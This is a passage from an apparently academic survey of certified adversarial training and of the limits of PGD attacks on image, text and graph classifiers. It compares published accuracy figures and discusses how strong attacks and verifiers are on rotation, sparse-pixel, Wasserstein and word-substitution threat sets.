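De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that the particular way of combining attacks and bounds matters little. What matters is a single setting, $\alpha$, that moves the loss continuously from the attack loss at $\alpha=0$ to the IBP loss at $\alpha=1$. They call such losses expressive. SABR qualifies, with $\lambda$ as the setting, and so do much simpler mixtures. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

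$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(x)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image that the attack returns. CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes a single loss:

$$L_{\text{CC}}=L\big((1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}\big)$$

A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses.

Suppose there is one rival class, the margin under attack is 1, and the IBP lower bound on the margin is −3. The attack loss is then 0.31 and the IBP loss is 3.05, and the true inner maximum lies somewhere between them. At $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is 0.59 for MTL-IBP, 0.44 for CC-IBP and 0.39 for Exp-IBP. All three are below ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss at a margin of zero, even though the image has not been shown to be robust, because the IBP bound is negative.

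The losses in SABR, TAPS, STAPS, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP are not true upper bounds on the worst-case loss, except at settings where they reduce to plain IBP. Wong and Kolter's loss is a true upper bound, as are the robust terms in IBP and CROWN-IBP training. Those two methods mix the robust term with the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, which can bring the total below the worst-case loss, but the robust term can be computed separately. For SABR and the other attack-based methods, the final guarantee comes from running a verifier after training, usually one based on branch and bound.

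The mixture whose loss is closest to the true inner maximum does not always give the best network. De Palma and colleagues compared losses on CIFAR-10 images held out of training, using a long branch-and-bound run as the best available stand-in for the inner maximum. The best networks came from losses above the branch-and-bound value at ε = 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Because that value is itself an upper bound, a loss above it is certainly above the true maximum.

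At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP achieved the best balance with $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01, so the training loss was almost entirely an attack loss. At 8/255, the best $\alpha$ was around 0.5. De Palma and colleagues suggest that larger radii require more weight on the IBP loss because branch and bound is less effective at those radii.

Fan and Li had already combined an attack loss with an IBP loss in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020). Their method, AdvIBP, computes both gradients at each step and moves in a direction between them. If the gradients conflict, it favours the attack loss when the attack is strong and the IBP loss when it is weak. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AdvIBP certified 48.34% of images, while MTL-IBP, which uses a plain weighted sum of the two losses, certified 63.24%. De Palma and colleagues also used a later method of initialising and regularising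 IBP training, so the weighted sum may not explain the whole difference.

### Accuracy compared with PGD training

Mao and colleagues retuned the main methods and trained them all on the same seven-layer convolutional network. The table adds two 2026 methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, which use the same design and learn partly from a PGD-trained network. It also includes the PGD-trained networks that De Palma used for this purpose.

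| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, ε = 0.3** | | | |
| PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 94.29% | 93.90% |
| SABR | 98.66% | 94.46% | 93.68% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255** | | | |
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
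| PGD, De Palma | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | | |
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| PGD, De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
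| CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The attack is AutoAttack for the PGD-trained networks and the two 2026 methods. For the other certified networks, Mao and colleagues combined PGD with a branch-and-bound search, and they found this combination slightly stronger on such networks.

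For the "about 0%" entries, Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first ten test images, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. Taken alone, that result is compatible with a certifiable share of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. De Palma's figures, which cover 500 images per network, confirm that the share is close to zero on CIFAR-10. In earlier tests, verifiers certified between 44% and 82% of images for smaller PGD-trained networks, so these zeros mostly reflect how hard the larger network is to analyse. The share was also higher on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, where De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of images for a PGD-trained network at ε = 1/255.

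On MNIST, AD-CERT's accuracy on unaltered images is only 0.58 points below that of PGD training. No attack in the threat set can bring the AD-CERT network's accuracy on these test images below its certified 93.98%, while AutoAttack has already brought the PGD-trained network's accuracy down to 93.83%. The 0.15-point difference is too small to show that one training method is generally better, but here the proof comes without any loss of measured robustness.

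The loss in accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT loses 9.5 points on unaltered images, and its certified accuracy is 7.3 points below PGD training's accuracy under attack. The PGD-trained network is probably still the more robust of the two. On small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy verifiers could determine almost exactly at this radius, strong attacks had overestimated it by at most 2.7 points. Even if AutoAttack overestimates by that much here, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy is above 69%, while AD-CERT's is at most 68.39%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. However, this comparison relies on extrapolation from smaller networks, while AD-CERT's certified accuracy does not.

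Certified training allows robustness to be proved, but at ε = 8/255 it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 25 points. The certified networks also seem to be at least five points less robust than good PGD training could make them, unless AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples at this radius than anyone has shown. Mao and colleagues' figures don't show this gap because their PGD-trained network is a weak baseline, scoring only 35.93% under AutoAttack. De Palma's PGD-trained network, with the same design, scores 41.62%, and Mądry's older one scores 44.04%.

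The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is narrow on all the certified networks, so attacks find nearly every adversarial example on these networks. For the IBP-trained network at 2/255, the gap is 0.11 points, or 11 of 10,000 images. It widens as training relies more on attacks, to 1.95 points for SABR, 3.28 for MTL-IBP and 6.19 for CC-Dist. Accuracy on unaltered images rises in the same order.

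We can infer little about PGD-trained networks from a narrow gap, however, because certified training also changes the loss surface that attacks search. Mao and colleagues found that this surface is less fragmented in certified networks. A narrow gap also doesn't mean that a network is good. Fan and Li give the extreme case of a ReLU network with only positive weights. Brightening any pixel raises every unit in such a network, so intervals bound each logit exactly, but few useful classifiers have this form.

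On CIFAR-10, SortNet, whose architecture is designed to limit how fast its output can change, certifies 40.39% of images at 8/255, well above every ReLU network in the table. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 54.84%. The gap between adversarial and certified training is far larger on ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues cite 57.70% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, on smaller images and at a quarter of that radius. Exp-IBP raised that to 13.30%, and CC-Dist has since reached 14.12%.

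### Learning from a PGD-trained teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate, but certified networks are easier to verify, so De Palma tried to transfer some of the accuracy of PGD-trained networks to certified ones through distillation. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). CC-Dist uses a PGD-trained teacher with the same architecture as the student and compares their features, which are the values just before the last layer.

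Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's under every allowed perturbation:

$$\max_{x'}\;\lVert h(x')-h^{t}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ and $h^t$ are the student's and teacher's features, and $x'$ ranges over the threat set. This maximum is as hard to compute as the inner maximum. An attack underestimates it and IBP overestimates it, so CC-Dist mixes the student's attacked features with their interval bounds, using the same $\alpha$ as in CC-IBP. It then adds the resulting term to the CC-IBP loss.

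At ε = 2/255, adding the teacher raised average accuracy over six runs from 79.83% to 81.59% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and from 69.03% to 70.62% under AutoAttack. Average certified accuracy rose from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only accuracy on unaltered images clearly improved, by about one percentage point. The student is far easier to verify than its teacher but less accurate.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

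$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(x)$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered one. It replaces the usual attack loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows and so never reaches its minimum. If the teacher gives the correct class 80% and a rival 10%, the first term is lowest when the student's margin between them is ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother. The first term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT's guarantee, like CC-Dist's, comes entirely from verification after training.

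The student must be trained on attacked images to acquire the teacher's robustness. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and matched the teacher's probabilities only on unaltered images, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Matching them on attacked images gave 73.62%. The best certified methods therefore still rely heavily on PGD for useful training examples, but verification no longer depends on PGD having found the worst ones.

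### Disputed comparisons

Small differences between these methods are hard to interpret because results for the same method vary between research groups. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist at 2/255, with the same teacher and code for both, and certified 65.20% of images with AD-CERT and 59.80% with CC-Dist. De Palma had reported about 64.4% for CC-Dist. The two CC-Dist results differ by more than four points, which is several times the gap between the best methods in the table. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist, or a different teacher, might narrow the gap between the two methods.

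Weak tuning has lowered the reported results of older methods most. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that, at 2/255, IBP certified 44.12% of CIFAR-10 images and CROWN-IBP certified 53.97%, a lead of nearly ten points. In Mao and colleagues' retuned tests, the lead at 2/255 was 1.1 points, and IBP certified more images than CROWN-IBP at 8/255. Retuned IBP certifies 35.28% at 8/255, and the best ReLU network in the table certifies 35.84%. Newer losses have therefore added about half a point of proven robustness at this radius, though they have also raised accuracy on unaltered images by five points or more.

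Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing single configurations at all. Every method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, and researchers usually publish results for only one configuration. For SABR, *Certified Training* reported 79.52% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.57% certified accuracy at 2/255, while Mao and colleagues' retuned version scored 77.86% and 63.61%. Neither is better on both measures, so ranking by certified accuracy alone favors configurations that give up more accuracy on unaltered images.

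Kaulen and colleagues compare methods by their Pareto fronts for accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. A method's front consists of the configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without losing on the other. The researchers used an automated search to vary all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the training radius and the number of PGD steps, and judged candidates with an incomplete verifier to save time. The search often found settings that were better on both measures than the published ones. Newer methods improved on older ones by less than the literature suggests, especially at larger radii, and no method was best everywhere. SABR was generally better where accuracy on unaltered images mattered most, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy did.

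Another problem is that De Palma and colleagues chose the settings for their main results using the test images, to match what they call seemingly standard practice in the field. Each proof of robustness on a test image is still valid, but the share of new images that can be certified could be somewhat lower.

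## Rotations, sparse changes and other continuous sets where PGD is weak

The experiments behind the universality claim used ℓ∞ balls, which suit PGD unusually well. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping each pixel. The valid pixel values also form a box, so clipping to both ranges gives exactly the nearest allowed image. The sign step moves all the pixels at once. The ball is also convex, meaning every image on the straight line between two allowed images is allowed, so small steps can reach any part of it.

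A defender may instead want robustness to rotations or to changes in a few pixels. PGD can search these threat sets too, and defenders can train on the attacks it finds, but some or all of the advantages above disappear. If PGD misses attacks, gradient search itself may be unsuited to the set, or a better gradient attack may find them. As with ℓ∞ balls, these misses are evidence against PGD training only if the network was trained on the set under attack, and results for other networks only compare attacks.

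### Rotations and translations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who can rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. Three of them had also worked on Mądry and colleagues' paper.

Rotating and shifting an image takes three parameters, an angle and two shifts. PGD can adjust them directly because the transformation interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which makes the loss differentiable in all three. Engstrom and colleagues compared 200 gradient steps from a random start with the worst of 10 random transformations and with a grid search over 775 combinations (31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts). The table gives accuracy for ordinary networks and for networks trained on random transformations from the same set.

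| Network | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, random transformations | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
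| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random transformations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

Ten random transformations beat 200 gradient steps on every network. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, gradient search was slightly weaker than a single random transformation. Part of this weakness was avoidable, because an attack that keeps the best point it visits should do at least as well as its random start.

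Most of the weakness probably comes from the loss surface. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many local maxima with low loss and, on MNIST, large flat regions. The angles that fool a network on a given image often form several separate ranges. A search over rotations and shifts has only three numbers to adjust, so it gets stuck more easily than a search in an ℓ∞ ball, which has hundreds of other pixels to try when changing one doesn't help. Because of interpolation, the gradient also depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a three-pixel shift. More restarts would help, but random points soon cover a three-dimensional set, so the gradient would contribute little. A more careful gradient search would have failed less badly, but the method itself is poorly suited to this set.

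Ten random tries also often fail to find a harmful transformation, because most images have only a few, as Engstrom and colleagues found. If 1% of the transformations fool the network on an image, ten tries find one only about 10% of the time.

Grid search would make training hundreds of times slower, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under grid search rose to 97.32% on MNIST, 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet.

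Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained networks using five PGD steps on the angle and shifts for each training image. They then tested the networks with both PGD and the 775-point grid.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | PGD | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% |
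| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% |

These networks were trained on PGD and tested only on attacks from their own threat set, yet PGD overestimated their accuracy by 8 to 28 points. Their true accuracy is probably a little lower than the coarser grid showed. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered measured accuracy by up to 2.5 points on similar networks trained on the worst of ten transformations, so the coarser grid misses few vulnerable images.

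PGD nevertheless supplied useful training examples, so here, as in one-step training on ℓ∞ balls, the training attack did not have to find the worst case to be useful. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under grid search was 58.29% after training on random transformations, 69.74% after training on PGD, and 71.17% after training on the worst of ten random transformations. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving the original and transformed images different outputs, accuracy was higher after training on PGD (77.80%) than on the worst of ten (75.90%).

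### ℓ1 balls and wasted budget

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier versions of PGD for ℓ1 balls were weak because they badly handled the requirement that each pixel value stay between 0 and 1. They were weak even though the set is convex and gradients are available for every pixel, conditions under which PGD should work well. On CIFAR-10, a common limit on the total change is ε = 12.

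After each gradient step, those versions projected the image onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped it to valid pixel values. In a made-up two-pixel example, the original values are 0.8 and 0.1, and ε is 0.8. A gradient step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.8 before projection and clipping.

1. The projection subtracts the same amount from both changes until they add up to ε. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.5 and 0.3.
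2. The first pixel can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the changes to 0.2 and 0.3.

The changes now add up to 0.5, and the attacker has wasted 0.3 of the budget. The clipped part of the first change could have gone to the second pixel. Croce and Hein's projection takes both limits into account at once. If a step proposes a change of size $c_i$ to pixel $i$, and the pixel has room to move by $\gamma_i$ in that direction, the size of the final change is

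$$\max\big(0,\;\min(c_i-\lambda,\;\gamma_i)\big)$$

If these changes fit within ε when $\lambda=0$, they need no reduction. Otherwise, the method sets $\lambda$ so that they add up to exactly ε. In the example, $\lambda=0.2$ gives changes of 0.2 and 0.6, which use the whole budget. If the loss were linear and equally sensitive to both pixels, these changes would raise it 60% more than the older method's would. Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never moves the image further from the original than the exact projection does, and usually moves it less. The exact method takes about the same time.

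The limits on pixel values also affect the gradient step. In an ℓ1 ball without them, the best change for a linear loss puts the whole budget on the one value with the largest gradient. A pixel value cannot change by the full budget of 12, so the attacker must push that value to its limit, then the value with the next-largest gradient, and so on. Croce and Hein calculate that this changes about 25 values on average in random images of roughly CIFAR-10's size. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack always changed the 1% of values with the largest gradients, or about 31 values.

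The best number of values to move varies with the image, the network and the remaining search time. Croce and Hein's version of Auto-PGD therefore starts by moving a fifth of all values and adjusts that share according to the best perturbation found so far. It also searches balls with three times and then twice the allowed radius before finishing in the ball with the allowed radius. Adding just the exact projection to the two older attacks improved them only slightly, so the new attack's advantage also depends on these changes to the search.

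Croce and Hein tested three published CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. The new estimates come from 1,000 test images.

| Network | Published accuracy | Tramèr and Boneh's PGD, 10 restarts | New gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several norms, average loss | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Several norms, worst loss at each step | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Several norms, learned noise | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |

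Adding FAB and an ℓ1 version of Square Attack to the better gradient attack broke no further images on any of the three. The earlier overestimates therefore probably came from a poor implementation.

The poor implementation did much more damage in training. Croce and Hein trained a network against ten steps of Tramèr and Boneh's attack. After about 4,000 training steps, accuracy under the new attack dropped to nearly 0%, though the network still resisted the training attack. This was catastrophic overfitting with a ten-step attack, and both attacks used the same convex threat set.

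Training on ten steps of the new attack did not collapse. The resulting network correctly classified 87.1% of unaltered images and 60.3% under the full set of new attacks. Five older attacks together reduced that to 59.7%, which may indicate slight overfitting to the training attack. Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation for the collapse with the older attack, but they suspect it happened because that attack always changed a similar number of pixel values, so training covered only part of the threat set. Making the older attack change 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy reached only about 50%.

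### Wasserstein sets

A Wasserstein set limits how much brightness an attacker can move and how far. The Wasserstein distance between two images with the same total brightness is the smallest total movement needed to rearrange one into the other, where each move counts as the amount of brightness times a function of the distance it travels. A slight shift of the whole image may be small by this measure, although it changes many pixel values.

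Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball is difficult because finding the nearest allowed image requires working out how much brightness to move between every pair of pixels, and an MNIST image has more than 600,000 pairs. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) made PGD feasible with an approximate projection that solves a smoothed version of the problem. The projected image stays inside the threat set, so every adversarial example the attack finds is valid, but it may be far from the nearest allowed image.

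Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error of an approximate projection on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them 0.5 apart, but the approximation left them between 0.267 and 0.437 apart, depending on the amount of smoothing. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the approximation pulled it to between 0.356 and 0.555 from the center. PGD with this projection therefore loses part of its progress at every step, even when it has not left the threat set. Less smoothing reduced the error but took more computation and eventually caused numerical problems.

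Wu and colleagues compute the projection accurately by adding a penalty on transport, weighted by $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem splits into a separate, easy calculation for each pixel that brightness leaves. They raise $\lambda$ if the resulting plan exceeds the transport limit and lower it if the plan falls below the limit, halving the range of possible values each time, which soon finds the right one. They also built an attack with the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each step it finds the best allowed point for a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way there.

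Wu and colleagues' two new attacks reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, where the earlier attack had left it at 65.6%. Both new attacks use gradients, so the earlier one failed because of its projection. Wu and colleagues also report that training on the new attacks made networks significantly more robust.

### Changing a few pixels

An ℓ0 set, which limits only the number of changed pixels, is not convex. If the limit is 20 and two perturbations each change 20 pixels, with none in common, the point halfway between them changes 40 and is outside the set. On a CIFAR-10 image, there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels.

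The obvious projection keeps the 20 largest changes and resets the others to zero, which makes it hard to replace one pixel with another. In a hypothetical example, the attacker may change only one pixel and has already raised pixel A by 0.5. The gradient for pixel B is three times as large, so the next step raises A by 0.1 and B by 0.3. The projection keeps A's total change of 0.6 and resets B to zero. This repeats at every step until A reaches its limit. Even then, B replaces A only if a single step raises B by more than A's total change.

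*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. It starts by choosing pixels at random and setting each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random. Like Square Attack, it then tries random changes and keeps those that help. Each change swaps some of the chosen pixels for new ones, with fewer swapped as the search goes on. The attack needs no projection because no candidate changes more pixels than permitted.

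By changing 50 of 50,176 pixels, Sparse-RS raised an ordinary ImageNet network's error to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for PGD with the simple projection. That network had not been trained on sparse changes. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) ran the same kind of comparison on networks that had been, and also built a better gradient attack.

Sparse PGD stores the size of each pixel's change separately from a score that determines which pixels to change. It updates both with gradients, then changes the 20 pixels with the highest scores. A pixel outside the current 20 keeps its score between steps, so it can gradually rise into the top 20, which the simple projection prevents. If the same 20 pixels stay selected for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu run two versions, one of which also updates the change sizes for pixels outside the current 20.

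The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels. The sparse PGD figures are for whichever version did better, and the last column combines both versions with Sparse-RS.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Simple PGD | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PGD | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Simple PGD, with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
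| Sparse PGD | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sparse PGD, with TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training on simple PGD produced almost no robustness, although the network seemed to withstand that attack on more than half of the images. Sparse PGD found most of the errors that simple PGD missed, so much of the gap came from simple PGD's poor projection. Training on sparse PGD instead raised accuracy under the combined attack from 2.4% to 36.2%, or from 4.5% to 61.7% with TRADES.

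But networks trained on sparse PGD resisted it much better than they resisted the random search attack Sparse-RS. Sparse PGD overestimated their accuracy by 39 points without TRADES and 20 points with it. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking and attribute it to the non-convex set, where projection often moves the search in a very different direction from the gradient. A better gradient attack might find the examples sparse PGD missed, but the improvement that repaired simple PGD stopped working once networks were trained on it. The true accuracies are probably even lower than Sparse-RS measured, because it was still finding new mistakes when it reached its limit of 10,000 queries.

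Random search gives the most accurate test of robustness to sparse changes, but it needs too many queries to replace gradients in training. When Zhong and Liu trained on Sparse-RS with 20 queries per image, the same number of steps they gave sparse PGD, the network gained very little robustness. The most accurate attack for testing rotations is also too slow to train on.

Results on larger images were mixed. On 100 ImageNet classes with 200 changed pixels, a network trained on sparse PGD had 77.8% accuracy under that attack and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. On traffic signs with 600 changed pixels, accuracy was 88.6% under sparse PGD and 88.4% under Sparse-RS. The two attacks together reduced it to 85.4%, so each succeeded on some images where the other failed.

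Gradients worked much better when the changed pixels had to form a patch. Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 network on single 5 × 5 patches and then attacked it with patches of the same size. Sparse PGD lowered its accuracy to 56.0%, while a version of Sparse-RS adapted to patches lowered it only to 72.9%. The set of patch changes is not convex either, but a 5 × 5 patch has only 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and most of the search is over colours, which gradients handle well. The huge number of ways to choose scattered pixels may therefore be a bigger obstacle for PGD than non-convexity alone.

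## Text, graphs and other discrete inputs

Changes to text and graphs are discrete. A word is either kept or replaced, and an edge between two nodes is either present or absent. By contrast, an attacker who may change only a few pixels of an image has to choose which ones, but can still adjust their colours gradually. To use PGD on text or graphs, the attacker has to enlarge the threat set to a continuous one, search that, and convert the result back into a valid input.

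### What the gradient leaves out

A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding. This gradient describes the effect of moving the embedding a tiny amount, but even the nearest allowed substitute word may have a distant embedding.

A gradient can misjudge the effect of adding an edge to a graph. Suppose $a$ is 0 if the edge is absent and 1 if it is present, and the loss is $2a^2-a$. The slope at $a=0$ is −1, which suggests that adding the edge would lower the loss, but adding it raises the loss from 0 to 1. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots the gradients of real candidate edges between these two states. The gradients change over that interval, so the gradient at one end can overestimate or underestimate the effect of the flip.

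The effect of one change also depends on which others are made. If the loss is $3ab-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if the corresponding edge is added and 0 otherwise, adding either edge alone lowers the loss by 1, but adding both raises it by 1. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) found several cases of both problems around every node of CoraML, a citation network.

Interactions matter because they rule out testing the changes one at a time. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, each position has six options, including the original word, and there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible sentences. If each substitution affected the loss independently, the attacker could test the 50 substitutes separately and combine the best ones. If they interact, the attacker may have to try every sentence. At 10,000 sentences a second, that would take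 under two hours for ten words and more than 11,000 years for twenty.

When a discrete threat set is small enough, researchers can run the network on every member of it and measure the true robust accuracy without a verifier.

### Typos and synonyms, checked exhaustively

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small text classifiers. On film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms or up to three characters with characters from neighbouring keys. On news articles from AG News, the limit was two characters. The largest threat sets had 5,136 members for SST words, 260,282 for AG News and 1,436,026 for SST characters.

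They compared four kinds of training. Data augmentation adds random members of the threat set to the training data. Adversarial training adds members found by HotFlip, a fast attack that uses gradients to choose substitutions. Interval training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of vulnerable texts that HotFlip failed to break, counting only texts the network classified correctly when unaltered.

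| Training | Unaltered texts | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive check | Vulnerable texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST, characters** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 38% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 36% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 92% |
| Interval | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0% |
| **SST, words** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 10% |
| Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 8% |
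| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 21% |
| Interval | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 13% |
| **AG News, characters** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 42% |
| Data augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 44% |
| Interval | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0% |

On SST characters, adversarial training appeared to add 38 points of robustness but actually added 15.5. The network had mostly learned to resist HotFlip specifically, much as image classifiers trained on FGSM learn to resist FGSM. On SST words, where the threat set is far smaller, training appeared to add 5.5 points and actually added 4.8.

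HotFlip is a weaker search than PGD with many restarts, so the 49-point overestimate on SST characters is weak evidence about PGD on images. It does show how badly a network can fail when the training attack covers little of a large discrete set. Interval training did best in every exhaustive check, but scored two to six points lower than ordinary training on unaltered texts.

To apply interval bounds, Huang and colleagues needed a continuous set that contains every allowed text without being much too large. Write $x$ for the original text's embeddings and $d_i$ for the change that one substitution makes. A text with three substitutions is then

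$$x+d_1+d_2+d_3=\tfrac13\big[(x+3d_1)+(x+3d_2)+(x+3d_3)\big]$$

A text that differs from $x$ by three substitutions is the average of three points, each of which applies one of the substitutions at three times its size. The set of all weighted averages of $x$ and such points therefore contains every text with up to three substitutions. A simple box around the allowed texts would also contain texts in which every symbol had changed.

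### Threat sets too large to enumerate

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word with one of up to eight similar words. The median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, then has $10^{31}$ versions, and the largest count is $10^{271}$. They could not check every version, so they computed upper and lower bounds on the true accuracy under this attack. The upper bound came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines promising versions of a text. The lower bound came from interval bounds, using the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all a word's substitutes.

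The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB and a simpler network on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Interval | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

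For interval training on IMDB, the two figures are less than a percentage point apart. For data augmentation, the true accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, and even the upper figure is far below what interval training guarantees. Interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%.

Jia and colleagues did not try adversarial training, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. Their results therefore show that random examples cover such a set poorly, but not how well examples found by search would do. The remaining errors fit this explanation. The genetic attack either broke the interval-trained network by changing a couple of words or failed completely, whereas it also broke the network trained with data augmentation by changing many words.

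A cruder defence would be to give similar words the same embedding, much as rounding MNIST pixels to black or white gives similar pixels the same value. But a chain of similar words would then all share one embedding, even if the words at its ends have very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", into a single class.

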